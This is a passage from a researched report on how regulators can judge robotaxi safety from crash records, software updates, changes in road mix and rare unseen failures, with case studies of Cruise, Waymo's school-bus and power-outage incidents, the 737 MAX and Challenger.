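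|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 131 | 76 percent fewer | 66 to 84 percent fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 38 | 35 percent fewer | 4 to 58 percent fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 21 | 71 percent fewer | 37 to 89 percent fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 1.9 | 4 percent more | 87 percent fewer to 3.7 times as many |

The Austin result means almost nothing, because one fewer crash would have changed it to a 48 percent reduction. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes.

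In San Francisco, Waymo's own figure is 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Much of the gap between that figure and Teoh and colleagues' estimate comes from the human crash rates used for comparison. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding cities, although Waymo mostly kept to San Francisco itself. Their human injury rate is about 1.3 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark, weighted towards the streets its cars use, is 6.7, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. If San Francisco's streets are that much more dangerous than the region's, Waymo's benchmark is fairer.

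The 35 percent also covers minor crashes, which police in the San Francisco area seem to record less often than police elsewhere. About 53 percent of the human-driven vehicles in the area's crash files were in crashes with an injury or death, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. If many minor human crashes are missing, human drivers look safer than they are. In the IIHS data, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is about 75 percent below that of human drivers, close to its results elsewhere.

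Reading crash reports also has a weakness, because the operators write them. Jang had a language model sort similar reports and compared the results with the coded fields in the same federal files. Of 512 crashes with a police agency named in those fields, the model classed 240 as not worth reporting to the police, nearly always because the written account never mentioned the police. Human readers relying on these accounts could miss some of the same crashes. Teoh and colleagues found police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes they had classed as not reportable.

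A third approach uses insurance claims, which depend less on how people fill in crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. That comparison addresses most of Koopman and Widen's worry that a new car's equipment, rather than its driving software, could explain its good record. However, Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on the study.

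### Criticisms and replies

Quartz reports that some people are calling for more independent evaluations, since much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Understanding AI notes that experts have found Waymo's methods credible, but that some scepticism is sensible whenever a company studies its own product. However, federal rules require Waymo to report crashes, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. An outside review of the federal reports, published in Understanding AI, found 78 driverless crashes with an injury or airbag deployment over a period in which Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles, which is roughly what Waymo's published rates would predict.

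Mileage is the part of the record outsiders can't easily check, and the IIHS analysis depends on it too. But the 68 percent reduction would disappear only if Waymo had driven just 16 million miles when it claimed 50 million.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, treats the whole question as open. This is fair for deaths but hard to defend for injuries. Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out that road casualties haven't fallen in the cities where Waymo operates. In San Francisco, injuries rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, an increase of 0.4 percent (the article says 2.6). Waymo drove about 37 million miles in the Bay Area in 2025. By Waymo's own figures, human drivers would have had roughly 145 more police-reported injury crashes over that distance, equal to about 5 percent of the city's injuries. Other changes in traffic could easily hide an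 effect of that size, and there would be no such effect if the taxi trips added to human driving instead of replacing it. In Phoenix, Waymo drove about 0.03 percent of the surface-street miles in 2023, so the city's totals can't show its effect.

TechSpot objects, much as the British consultation does, that average drivers are not careful drivers. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The objection matters less for serious crashes, because careful drivers would need at least 85 percent fewer than average to match even the upper end of Waymo's interval, which seems unlikely. But in San Francisco they would need only 35 percent fewer crashes of all kinds to match the IIHS figure, which seems quite possible. Driverless taxis could instead be compared with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety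 of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) did this with Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles for that comparison. Waymo says there are still no public data on professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

Critics also point out that the cars keep to mapped urban roads. Leaving motorways out of the benchmark and weighting it by district partly corrects for this, but doesn't account for time of day or the speed of individual streets. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. If Waymos also do more of their driving on slow streets, their crashes would be milder for reasons unrelated to the software. But 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human ones,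 so its cars may do more of their driving at night, which is riskier. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the record contains little evidence about driving in it.

Many of the cars are also empty, so nobody inside can be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Jang calculates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in line with Jang's figures for occupied cars, its 82 percent reduction in those crashes would shrink to roughly 72 percent. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which they deploy are also down by 82 percent. This shows that most of the benefit comes from having fewer violent crashes.

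Waymo's cars can contact a remote human agent for help in confusing situations. Waymo says the agents supply information while the software drives, and that an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. The record measures the whole service, including the agents. It would become less relevant if the fleet grew but the number of agents didn't, so a permit based on this record should also specify the level of remote support.

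*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Crash rates don't include incidents such as a car blocking an ambulance without touching anything. A good average also doesn't excuse a specific fault, which is why NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in January 2026.

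### Operators that publish less

Ten crashes would be a terrible record over 100,000 miles but an excellent one over 100 million, so a crash count can't be judged without the mileage. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. AGI Friday attempts to compare Tesla's robotaxis with Waymo, Zoox and human drivers, and concludes that everything except the Waymo figures depends on a "dizzying number of assumptions".

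Tesla could show something useful with far fewer miles than Waymo has driven. At the average benchmark for Waymo's cities, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show with 95 percent confidence that Tesla's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Showing the same for serious injuries would take about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash. The 260,000 miles that ten taxis could have driven in Las Vegas before the Nevada commissioners' decision fall well short of both. Human drivers would have had about one injury crash over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 37 percent chance of having none.

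An analyst without mileage data can still compare the mix of crashes, as Jang does. The comparison can show that single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash too often. An analyst can also easily mistake Waymo's record for the industry's. When Jang selected crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which the operator had entered "none" for the driver, 455 of the 456 were Waymo's, because its rival Cruise listed driverless cars as having a remote operator.

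Regulators can fix this by making mileage reporting a condition of the permit. Chen and Shladover could calculate rates for Cruise because California's utilities commission had collected data on its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues want a national requirement to report mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also warn that reading every crash report by hand won't be feasible as fleets grow.

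### The record and wider permissions

Waymo has expanded its service as its record has grown. By June 2026 it had connected its service area around San Francisco, added airport trips and driven enough in Atlanta for a statistically significant result. The California and Nevada approvals followed in August.

The timing doesn't show that the statistics persuaded anyone. California's rules don't require an operator to beat a human crash rate. Nevada approved as many cars for Aviari as for Waymo, and five times as many for Tesla. The length of the published record therefore can't have determined the numbers, though operators also choose how many cars to apply for.

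Waymo uses its safety case to decide, before release, whether a new version of its software is safe enough. It uses the crash comparison afterwards to check whether that process has been working, and doesn't present the statistics as its reason for expanding. The comparison is also too coarse a basis for approving a particular version, because it pools miles from every version of the software and hardware since driverless service began.

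## Deciding whether old experience counts after an update or a move

An operator's mileage usually comes from several versions of its software and a changing mix of roads, so a regulator has to decide how much of it still applies. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death, but only the last 10 million with its current software. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 deaths per 100 million miles if every mile counts, and 30 if only the current version's miles do. The lower figure is valid only if the current version is at least as safe as the earlier ones. The same problem arises when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

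### Proven in use

The strictest rule is in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It allows a supplier to argue that a component is "proven in use" because it has run long enough without a dangerous failure. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) says that this record must come from an identical system under identical conditions of use, so experience with a slightly different version doesn't count.

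The automation equipment maker Omron reads the standard less strictly, explaining that a claim needs further analysis and testing if the earlier conditions differ in any way. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, points out that the standard's software part requires only "sufficiently similar" use, and argues that this is too lax.

In Ladkin's invented example, a hundred temperature sensors have run version 1.4 of their software for a total of just over 500,000 hours without a dangerous failure. A new customer can tolerate one such failure per 100,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 hours without one would be enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the sensor meets this limit, so the record looks more than adequate.

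But the customer's plant reaches extreme temperatures for a few hours every day. The older plants reached them only when something went wrong, and then they shut down and the software restarted. The supplier also had to replace some chips, and the new ones report more errors in extreme conditions. Repeated bursts of errors overflow the memory for logging them, and the software stops. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, roughly 300 times as often as the customer can tolerate. The assessor had accepted the two uses as similar because both were within the sensor's specification.

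Statisticians would have required the software to receive the same mix of inputs as before, and the supplier to have detected every past failure. Ladkin wanted the standard to include both requirements. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, a draft from the same year, would have required the relevant statistical properties of past and future use to be identical.

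That would have prevented the sensor's failures, but when the supplier in the story fixes the fault and releases version 1.5, the new version has to build up its own record. A rule that resets the record after each update gives suppliers a reason to leave known faults unfixed. It would also be hard to apply to driverless cars. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, manufacturers must certify that they will provide updates as necessary to improve safety, and that they have processes for keeping maps current.

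Salako and colleagues object that the strict rule throws away relevant evidence. They accept that a small change can make a system much less reliable, but say this is rare. The old record therefore becomes a little less relevant after a small change, and it is difficult to work out how much less.

### Confidence in improvement

They solve this by asking the assessor for a probability that the new version, or the new place, is no worse than the old one. They call this "confidence in improvement", although nothing has to improve. Conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method used earlier for staged expansion, combines this probability with the old and new records to give a minimum confidence in the new situation.

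The assessor needs grounds for the probability. One could be that engineers have fixed a known defect and changed nothing else. The new version should then avoid some of the old version's failures, whatever the old failure rate was. This reasoning fails if the repair introduces a worse fault. Salako and colleagues would base the probability on how often repairs have reduced reliability in systems of similar complexity, under similar procedures for approving changes.

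That history needs to be long, because by the 3/n rule a developer needs about 300 past repairs, none harmful, to show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 in 100 does harm. It's also hard to be sure that a past repair was harmless if the failures it might have caused are rare.

The assessment is harder still if a crash revealed the defect, because the calculations by Salako and colleagues cover only records without failures. The researchers warn that reassessing a repaired system from scratch can give too optimistic a result if the assessor ignores what the failure implies about the original assumptions. For example, if a design review should have caught the fault, the assessor has reason to trust the developer's other reviews less.

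The case for counting old experience is usually stronger when the change is an added safety monitor. Suppose an independent monitor can stop the car but doesn't otherwise change how it drives. The car then fails dangerously only when the driving software fails and the monitor doesn't prevent the harm. The old car would also have failed in all of those situations, so the new failure rate can't be higher, even if nobody knows either rate.

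This argument fails if the monitor can itself cause harm, for example by braking hard in front of a truck when there is no danger. An addition can also disturb the system around it. The logging software in Ladkin's sensor was added only to record errors, but it stopped the sensor from working.

Small doubts about individual updates also add up. If an operator releases an update every two weeks and is 99 percent confident that each is harmless, it can be only about 77 percent confident that all 26 updates in a year were harmless, assuming the risks are independent. A record from a year ago may deserve much less weight than one from last month, even if no single update looked risky.

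### Two cities

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies this method to a car that moves from City A to City B. Before any driving in City A, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is at least 100 times as safe there as human drivers. As in the earlier example, after 69 million miles there without a death, the assessor becomes 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The number of miles needed to reach the same confidence in City B depends on how sure the assessor is that City B is no worse than City A.

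| Confidence that City B is no worse | Minimum confidence in City B after the miles in City A | Further miles needed in City B without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 95 percent | None |
| 99 percent | 94 percent | About 19 million |
| 80 percent | 74 percent | About 177 million |

The paper gives the last figure as around 170 million, but its formula gives 177 million. In that case, City B needs more than twice as many miles as City A did, even though the car has a good record and the assessor thinks City B is probably no worse.

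This happens because the 90 percent confidence from design evidence applied only to City A. The assessor's confidence in City B depends on two claims, that the car is very safe in City A and that City B is no worse. The assessor has 10 percent doubt about the first claim and 20 percent doubt about the second. In the worst case, these doubts don't overlap and add up to 30 percent, so the assessor starts with 70 percent confidence in City B. The calculation then covers three possibilities.

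| Possibility | Probability at the start | After 69 million miles in City A without a death |
|---|---|---|
| The car is 100 times as safe as human drivers in both cities | 70 percent | 74 percent |
| It is slightly worse than human drivers in both | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| It is almost perfectly safe in City A but slightly worse than human drivers in City B | 20 percent | 21 percent |

The miles driven without a death in City A make it less likely that the car is dangerous in both cities. They aren't evidence against the car being almost perfectly safe in City A but dangerous in City B, because such a car would also have had no deaths in City A. Only driving in City B can provide that evidence.

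If the assessor ignored City A's record and started again in City B, the 69 million miles that were enough in City A would be enough again only if the assessor could justify the same 90 percent confidence in City B from design evidence, for example by testing the car in simulations of the city's junctions.

If that evidence exists, the assessor can use it together with the old record. Salako and colleagues analyse this case with a human death rate rounded to one per 100 million miles. Without City A's record, City B would need about 75 million miles. By their formula, it would need only about 17 million if City A had 460 million miles without a death and the assessor were 95 percent confident that City B is no worse than City A.

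More miles in City A would then *increase* the number needed in City B. An extremely long record makes it more likely that the car is almost perfectly safe in City A, and under the worst-case belief, such a car is slightly too dangerous in City B. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this belief, since experience gives little reason to hold it. They suggest that when the worst case looks absurd, the assessor may have left out relevant knowledge.

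Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) show in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that, to remove the problem, the assessor has to believe the new version is probably no worse than the old one, however safe the old one was. Fixing a defect or adding a monitor can justify that belief, but general statistics about a better development process can't, because they describe typical products rather than these two versions.

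With this stronger belief, more good experience with the old version always helps. Until the new version has driven any miles, this experience can bring confidence in it close to the assessor's confidence in the change, but not above it. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that an added monitor did no harm, even an unlimited record from before the change can't guarantee more than 99 percent confidence in the car with the monitor.

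### When the share of hard roads rises

A car can also become more dangerous without a software change, because it drives more in difficult conditions. Suppose a permit allows no more than one injury crash per million miles, and a fleet has the following record.

| | Miles | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy roads | 18 million | 4 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
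| Hard roads | 2 million | 8 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| All roads | 20 million | 12 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

The fleet meets the limit, even at the upper bound. The operator then expands into the city centre, and the share of miles on hard roads rises from 10 to 30 percent. If the car drives as before on each type of road, its expected rate is 0.7 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 4.0, or about 1.4 crashes per million miles. The fleet would exceed the limit once hard roads made up about 21 percent of its miles. Human drivers probably crash more on those roads too, so a comparison with them should use the same new mix of roads.

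A single rate for all roads gives no warning of this, so Popov (2025) objects to methods that treat every mile as equally risky. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov sets out a four-step alternative.

1. Divide the operational design domain into separate conditions, such as motorways in rain or city streets at night.
2. Estimate the share of miles in each condition from where the cars have driven.
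3. Estimate the accident rate in each condition from the miles and accidents recorded there.
4. Multiply each rate by its share of the miles, and add the results.

The model treats both the shares and the rates as uncertain and updates them as new data arrive. In one of Popov's invented examples, five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident, but the forecast gets worse because 127 of those miles are in the worst condition. That condition's expected share of miles rises from 10 percent to about 23 percent. Its estimated accident rate falls from 6.6 to 4.7 per 1,000 miles but is still far above the rates in the other conditions.

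With Popov's figures, the average forecast rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles. If the mix of conditions had stayed the same, the clean miles would have lowered it to about 2.0. A single-rate model counts the 500 miles as evidence of lower risk because it doesn't account for the change in mix.

The size of the effect depends on how firmly the assessor believed in the original mix. In this example, the starting belief carries only as much weight as 100 miles of driving, so 500 new miles outweigh it. If the operator had chosen difficult routes for a short test, the assessor should not assume that passengers would travel on the same routes. The assessor should use the accident rates from the test but estimate the mix separately.

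Popov's model makes that possible. When a fleet moves, an assessor can combine its accident rate in each condition with the mix of conditions expected in the new region, estimated from human driving there if necessary. The same method can identify individual cars at higher risk. In the example, one car drives 45 of its 100 miles in the worst condition, so its forecast is worse than the fleet's. The manufacturer could warn that car's owner without recalling the others.

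The method can't supply evidence about conditions the fleet has never driven in. Popov's example is extreme weather in polar regions, where data from moderate climates may be of little help. If 5 percent of the miles in a new city involve snow and the fleet has never driven in snow, its record sets no upper limit on the accident rate for those miles. The permit should exclude driving in snow until other evidence is available.

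Dividing the record also leaves less evidence about each condition. Suppose the 20 million miles in the example above had produced no injury crashes and were spread evenly over 20 conditions. The upper bound in each condition would still be 3 crashes per million miles, 20 times the bound for the whole record. An assessor should therefore separate conditions only if they have good reason to expect crash rates to differ.

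Popov's model partly avoids the problem by starting with a full probability distribution for the accident rate in each condition. But conservative Bayesian inference was meant to save the assessor from having to specify one. Popov also assumes that evidence about one condition reveals nothing about the others, although a single software fault could cause crashes in several. He suggests ways to include such links but doesn't yet have a credible way to estimate them. Cars may also record the wrong condition, which would put miles and accidents in the wrong category.

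The model still needs to be tested on real data. Popov looked for suitable records in accident databases from the US, the UK and Germany, but found none with enough detail.

### Logs, tests and permits

Operators can collect that detail themselves by logging the software version and driving conditions for uneventful miles as well as for crashes.

If software versions are recorded, a regulator can calculate the upper bound twice, once for the current version alone and once for the whole record. For the fleet at the start of this section, the results are 30 and 3 deaths per 100 million miles. If the fleet would qualify for expansion even at the higher figure, the regulator doesn't need to decide whether miles driven by earlier versions count. If it qualifies only at the lower figure, the operator should have to explain why the current version is no worse than the earlier ones.

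The regulator can use separate bounds for each condition in a similar way. In the injury example, weighting the two upper bounds by the new mix gives a cautious estimate of about 2.5 crashes per million miles, with at least 90 percent confidence that both bounds hold. That estimate is well above the permit's limit of one, so the regulator could allow growth on easy roads while keeping a cap on hard ones.

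Regression tests can support the claim that an update did no harm. Engineers run the new version on situations the old one handled correctly, including recorded near misses and past failures, and check that nothing has got worse. The tests are less helpful with new faults that appear only in unrecorded situations. Ladkin's supplier also analyses how the changed logging software interacts with the unchanged part that processes temperatures, which gives the supplier a better reason to keep relying on the unchanged part.

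A permit can specify which changes require a new review. California's rules list seven, according to Covington, including a different level of automation and different days of operation. An earlier version of the rules, in the California Code of Regulations' *Amendment of Application*, already required manufacturers to submit an amended application before making certain changes.

| | First deployment permit | Change to an existing permit |
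|---|---|---|
| Light vehicle | 50,000 test miles in each of two phases | 25,000 test miles |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 test miles in each of two phases | 250,000 test miles, up to 200,000 of them outside California |
| Safety case | Required | Updated version required |

The lower mileage gives an operator some credit for experience, but the amount of credit doesn't depend on how good its record is. As with a first permit, the test miles can reveal only obvious problems, so approval has to rest mainly on the updated safety case. The required miles must cover the whole intended operational design domain, which helps prevent operators from testing only on easy roads.

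Truck manufacturers can use test results from other states if the operational design domain there is "the same or comparable". Ladkin's sensor is a good reason to check such a claim carefully. Two routes could have the same speed limit and road types but very different amounts of fog, and a domain description that merely permits fog wouldn't show the difference.

The minimum mileage is also the same for every listed change, so an operator that wants to start running on Sundays has to drive as many test miles as one that changes the level of automation. A regulator designing a new system could instead match the evidence to the change and approve some routine changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical AI. Adding Sundays might need only a check that traffic is similar to other days. A new level of automation changes who is responsible for driving, so miles driven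 under the old arrangement may be weak evidence of how well people and software will manage the new one.

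## Allowing for rare failures the record does not contain

A record can leave out the failures that would do the most harm, even if every mile in it comes from the current software and the right mix of roads. Those failures may be rare, they may arise only in situations the fleet has never been in, or they may come from a single cause that affects many cars on the same day. The 3/n rule fully covers only the first case, rare events in familiar conditions, because n has to count the opportunities for a failure to happen.

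| Problem | Example | What counts as one opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| A rare event in familiar conditions | A child runs out from behind a parked van | A mile of ordinary driving |
| A kind of event the fleet has never met | The first major earthquake | An earthquake, so there have been none |
| One cause that strikes the whole fleet | A citywide power cut | A power cut, however many cars are out |

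Whether it has ten cars or 10,000, a fleet that has come through five citywide power cuts without failing could still fail in up to 45 percent of future ones, at 95 percent confidence.

A shared cause of failure can also stay hidden for a long time. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day, independently of the others. The fleet averages one stall a day, and within a few months the operator has a good estimate of the rate. Now suppose instead that each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a shared fault stalls every taxi, and that taxis never stall for any other reason. The average is still one stall a day, but the fleet has a 74 percent chance of going 300 days without any.

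Some events that a fleet has never met, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, could have happened on any ordinary day. The 3/n rule puts an upper bound on how often all such events together cause crashes, however many kinds there are. But it can't show whether the developer is running out of kinds to fix.

### Why fixing past surprises may barely help

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, worked out how much a developer gains by fixing each problem found in testing. In his example, a car runs into an unsafe surprise once per million miles and is tested for a billion miles. The gain depends on how many types of surprise there are.

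| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| How often each type occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types seen during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1 percent, nearly all of them once |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every type seen | Very long, if all the fixes work | 1.01 million miles |

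With 100,000 types, the distribution has what Koopman calls a heavy tail, meaning that the rare types are so numerous that together they make up much of the risk. A developer would have to test for about 69 billion miles to see half of them, which would halve the rate of surprises.

Koopman treated the heavy tail as an open question in 2018, but he has since become more pessimistic. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he doubts that anyone will solve the problem in the foreseeable future and argues that robotaxi companies have in effect conceded this by relying on remote human assistants.

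However, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90 percent of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that tests should cover ordinary driving as well as extremes. But if other drivers cause many of these crashes, as is probably true of Waymo's rear-end collisions, the figure is weak evidence of which situations the software handles badly.

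The disagreement is also partly about what "edge case" means. Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, including new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should stop and then proceed at a fixed stop sign that a pedestrian is leaning on, but wait at one that a road worker is holding. By this definition nearly every software mistake is an edge case, so the claim that edge cases cause mistakes is hard to test.

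### Estimating how much is still unseen

Koopman's two imaginary cars have the same number of surprises in testing and differ in how often the types repeat. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked out how to use such repeats while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. By their estimate,

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all events seen.

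Suppose a fleet has logged 200 surprises in 10 million miles, and analysts have sorted them into 60 types.

| Times seen | Types | Surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 30 | 30 |
| Twice | 10 | 20 |
| Three times or more | 20 | 150 |

The estimate is 30/200, or 15 percent, which is the share of surprises in the log that would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. A surprise would have been new only if its type appears once in the log, as 30 of the 200 do. With so few events the estimate is rough, and a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 22 percent.

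This fleet has 20 surprises per million miles, so about three per million are of types it hasn't encountered. If engineers fixed all 60 known types perfectly, those three would remain. The estimated share of surprises that are new types would be close to zero for Koopman's car with 100 types of surprise and about 99 percent for the car with 100,000. An operator can therefore use its own log to judge whether fixing known problems is likely to be enough.

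*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to types of case that a system has met too few times to handle reliably. Even a small share of unfamiliar cases can account for most of the errors. If a system is right on 99.9 percent of familiar cases and 90 percent of unfamiliar ones, and 5 percent of cases are unfamiliar, those cases account for about 84 percent of errors.

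The result depends heavily on how analysts define a type. In a set of 275 hospital admissions, Pal and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of cases have diagnoses with fewer than five examples. With so few admissions and so many possible diagnoses, few diagnoses could have reached five. An operator could get a reassuringly low figure by sorting its surprises into a few broad types, so a regulator should agree on the categories before anyone counts.

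The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) models sampling as drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back, but a new city or a software update can change the mix of possible failures. Failures with a shared cause also distort the estimate. If a power cut added 1,600 stalls of a single new type to the log above, the estimate would fall from 15 percent to under 2, although the operator would have learned about only that one type. Analysts should count the power cut as one event.

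Finally, the estimate gives the chance of a new type of event but not its severity, which could range from a harmless hesitation to a fatal crash.

### Cruise's pedestrian crash

In September 2023 Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, reported that its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over their first million driverless miles. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and, as Liu and colleagues note, dragged her about 20 feet. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which moving out of the lane is often sensible.

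A low collision rate is no evidence of what a car will do when a person is underneath it. The record presumably contained no such cases, and a much longer one might not have contained any either. Engineers could have found the fault by asking when pulling over after a crash would be dangerous.

Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying, among other reasons, that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. Regulators depend on operators for most of what they know about a fleet, so a false report about one crash casts doubt on the rest of the record.

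### Waymo and school buses

Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That autumn, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and the software in some cars then determined that they were blocking a school bus and should move. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

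NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, which works out to one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, the first 100 million miles would have produced about 85 citations. The fault was not especially rare, but most of the record came from software that didn't have it. The fault also would not have shown up in a crash count, because nobody was hit.

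Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update, and that NHTSA has opened a review of whether the update was adequate. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train the cars as a sign that retraining may not remove unsafe behavior. He suspects that end-to-end machine learning makes such behavior harder to correct, but calls this speculation.

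At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and prompted a remote agent to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. An analyst who logged every case as "passed a school bus" might expect one software fix to prevent them all.

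Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that this process had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and their requests came in faster than the agents could answer.

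An invented example shows why small outages gave no warning. Suppose 1,000 taxis each request help once an hour, or ten times an hour in a blackout, and the agents can answer 2,000 requests an hour. If a blackout affects 50 taxis, the agents get 1,450 requests an hour and can keep up. If it affects 300, they get 3,700. After an hour, 1,700 requests are waiting, and a taxi that requests help then will wait about 50 minutes.

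Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times during a December power outage in San Francisco, according to company data reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). SFCTA, the county transportation authority, puts the number of stalled taxis at over 1,500, but one taxi can stop several times. People had to retrieve taxis by hand in at least 63 cases, and the stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent.

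Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Crashes per mile don't measure that kind of failure. A regulator would have needed to know how many agents were on duty and what happened when many cars called them at once. At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars.

San Francisco has since had two more such disruptions. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) covers gridlock involving Waymo's cars during the Fourth of July celebrations. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams in November because they couldn't get through flooded streets. With three disruptions of three types, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the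 next will be of a new type is 100 percent. Three events are too few for a reliable estimate, but they give no reason to think that the city has already seen every type.

### The 737 MAX and the Space Shuttle

Boeing's 737 MAX flew passengers for 17 months without a fatal accident, and earlier 737s had been in service for decades. Much of that earlier record didn't apply to the MAX, because Boeing had added software that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018, a false reading triggered the software and led to a crash in Indonesia that killed 189 people.

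The US aviation regulator told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, the regulator estimated in December 2018 that the fleet could have as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The next crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people.

In Bishop and colleagues' calculation, most of a new system's expected risk comes from the chance that its safety claim is wrong. This suggests how a regulator might have interpreted the first crash. If the design caused a crash, the claim was almost certainly wrong, and the regulator should immediately stop relying on the original figure.

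The Space Shuttle's flight record contained a warning before Challenger was lost in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the loss, described the problem in an appendix to its report. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which were not designed to erode. Because those flights had ended safely, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. When the gas had eroded a seal by a third of its radius, they said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this with a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was built to carry. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

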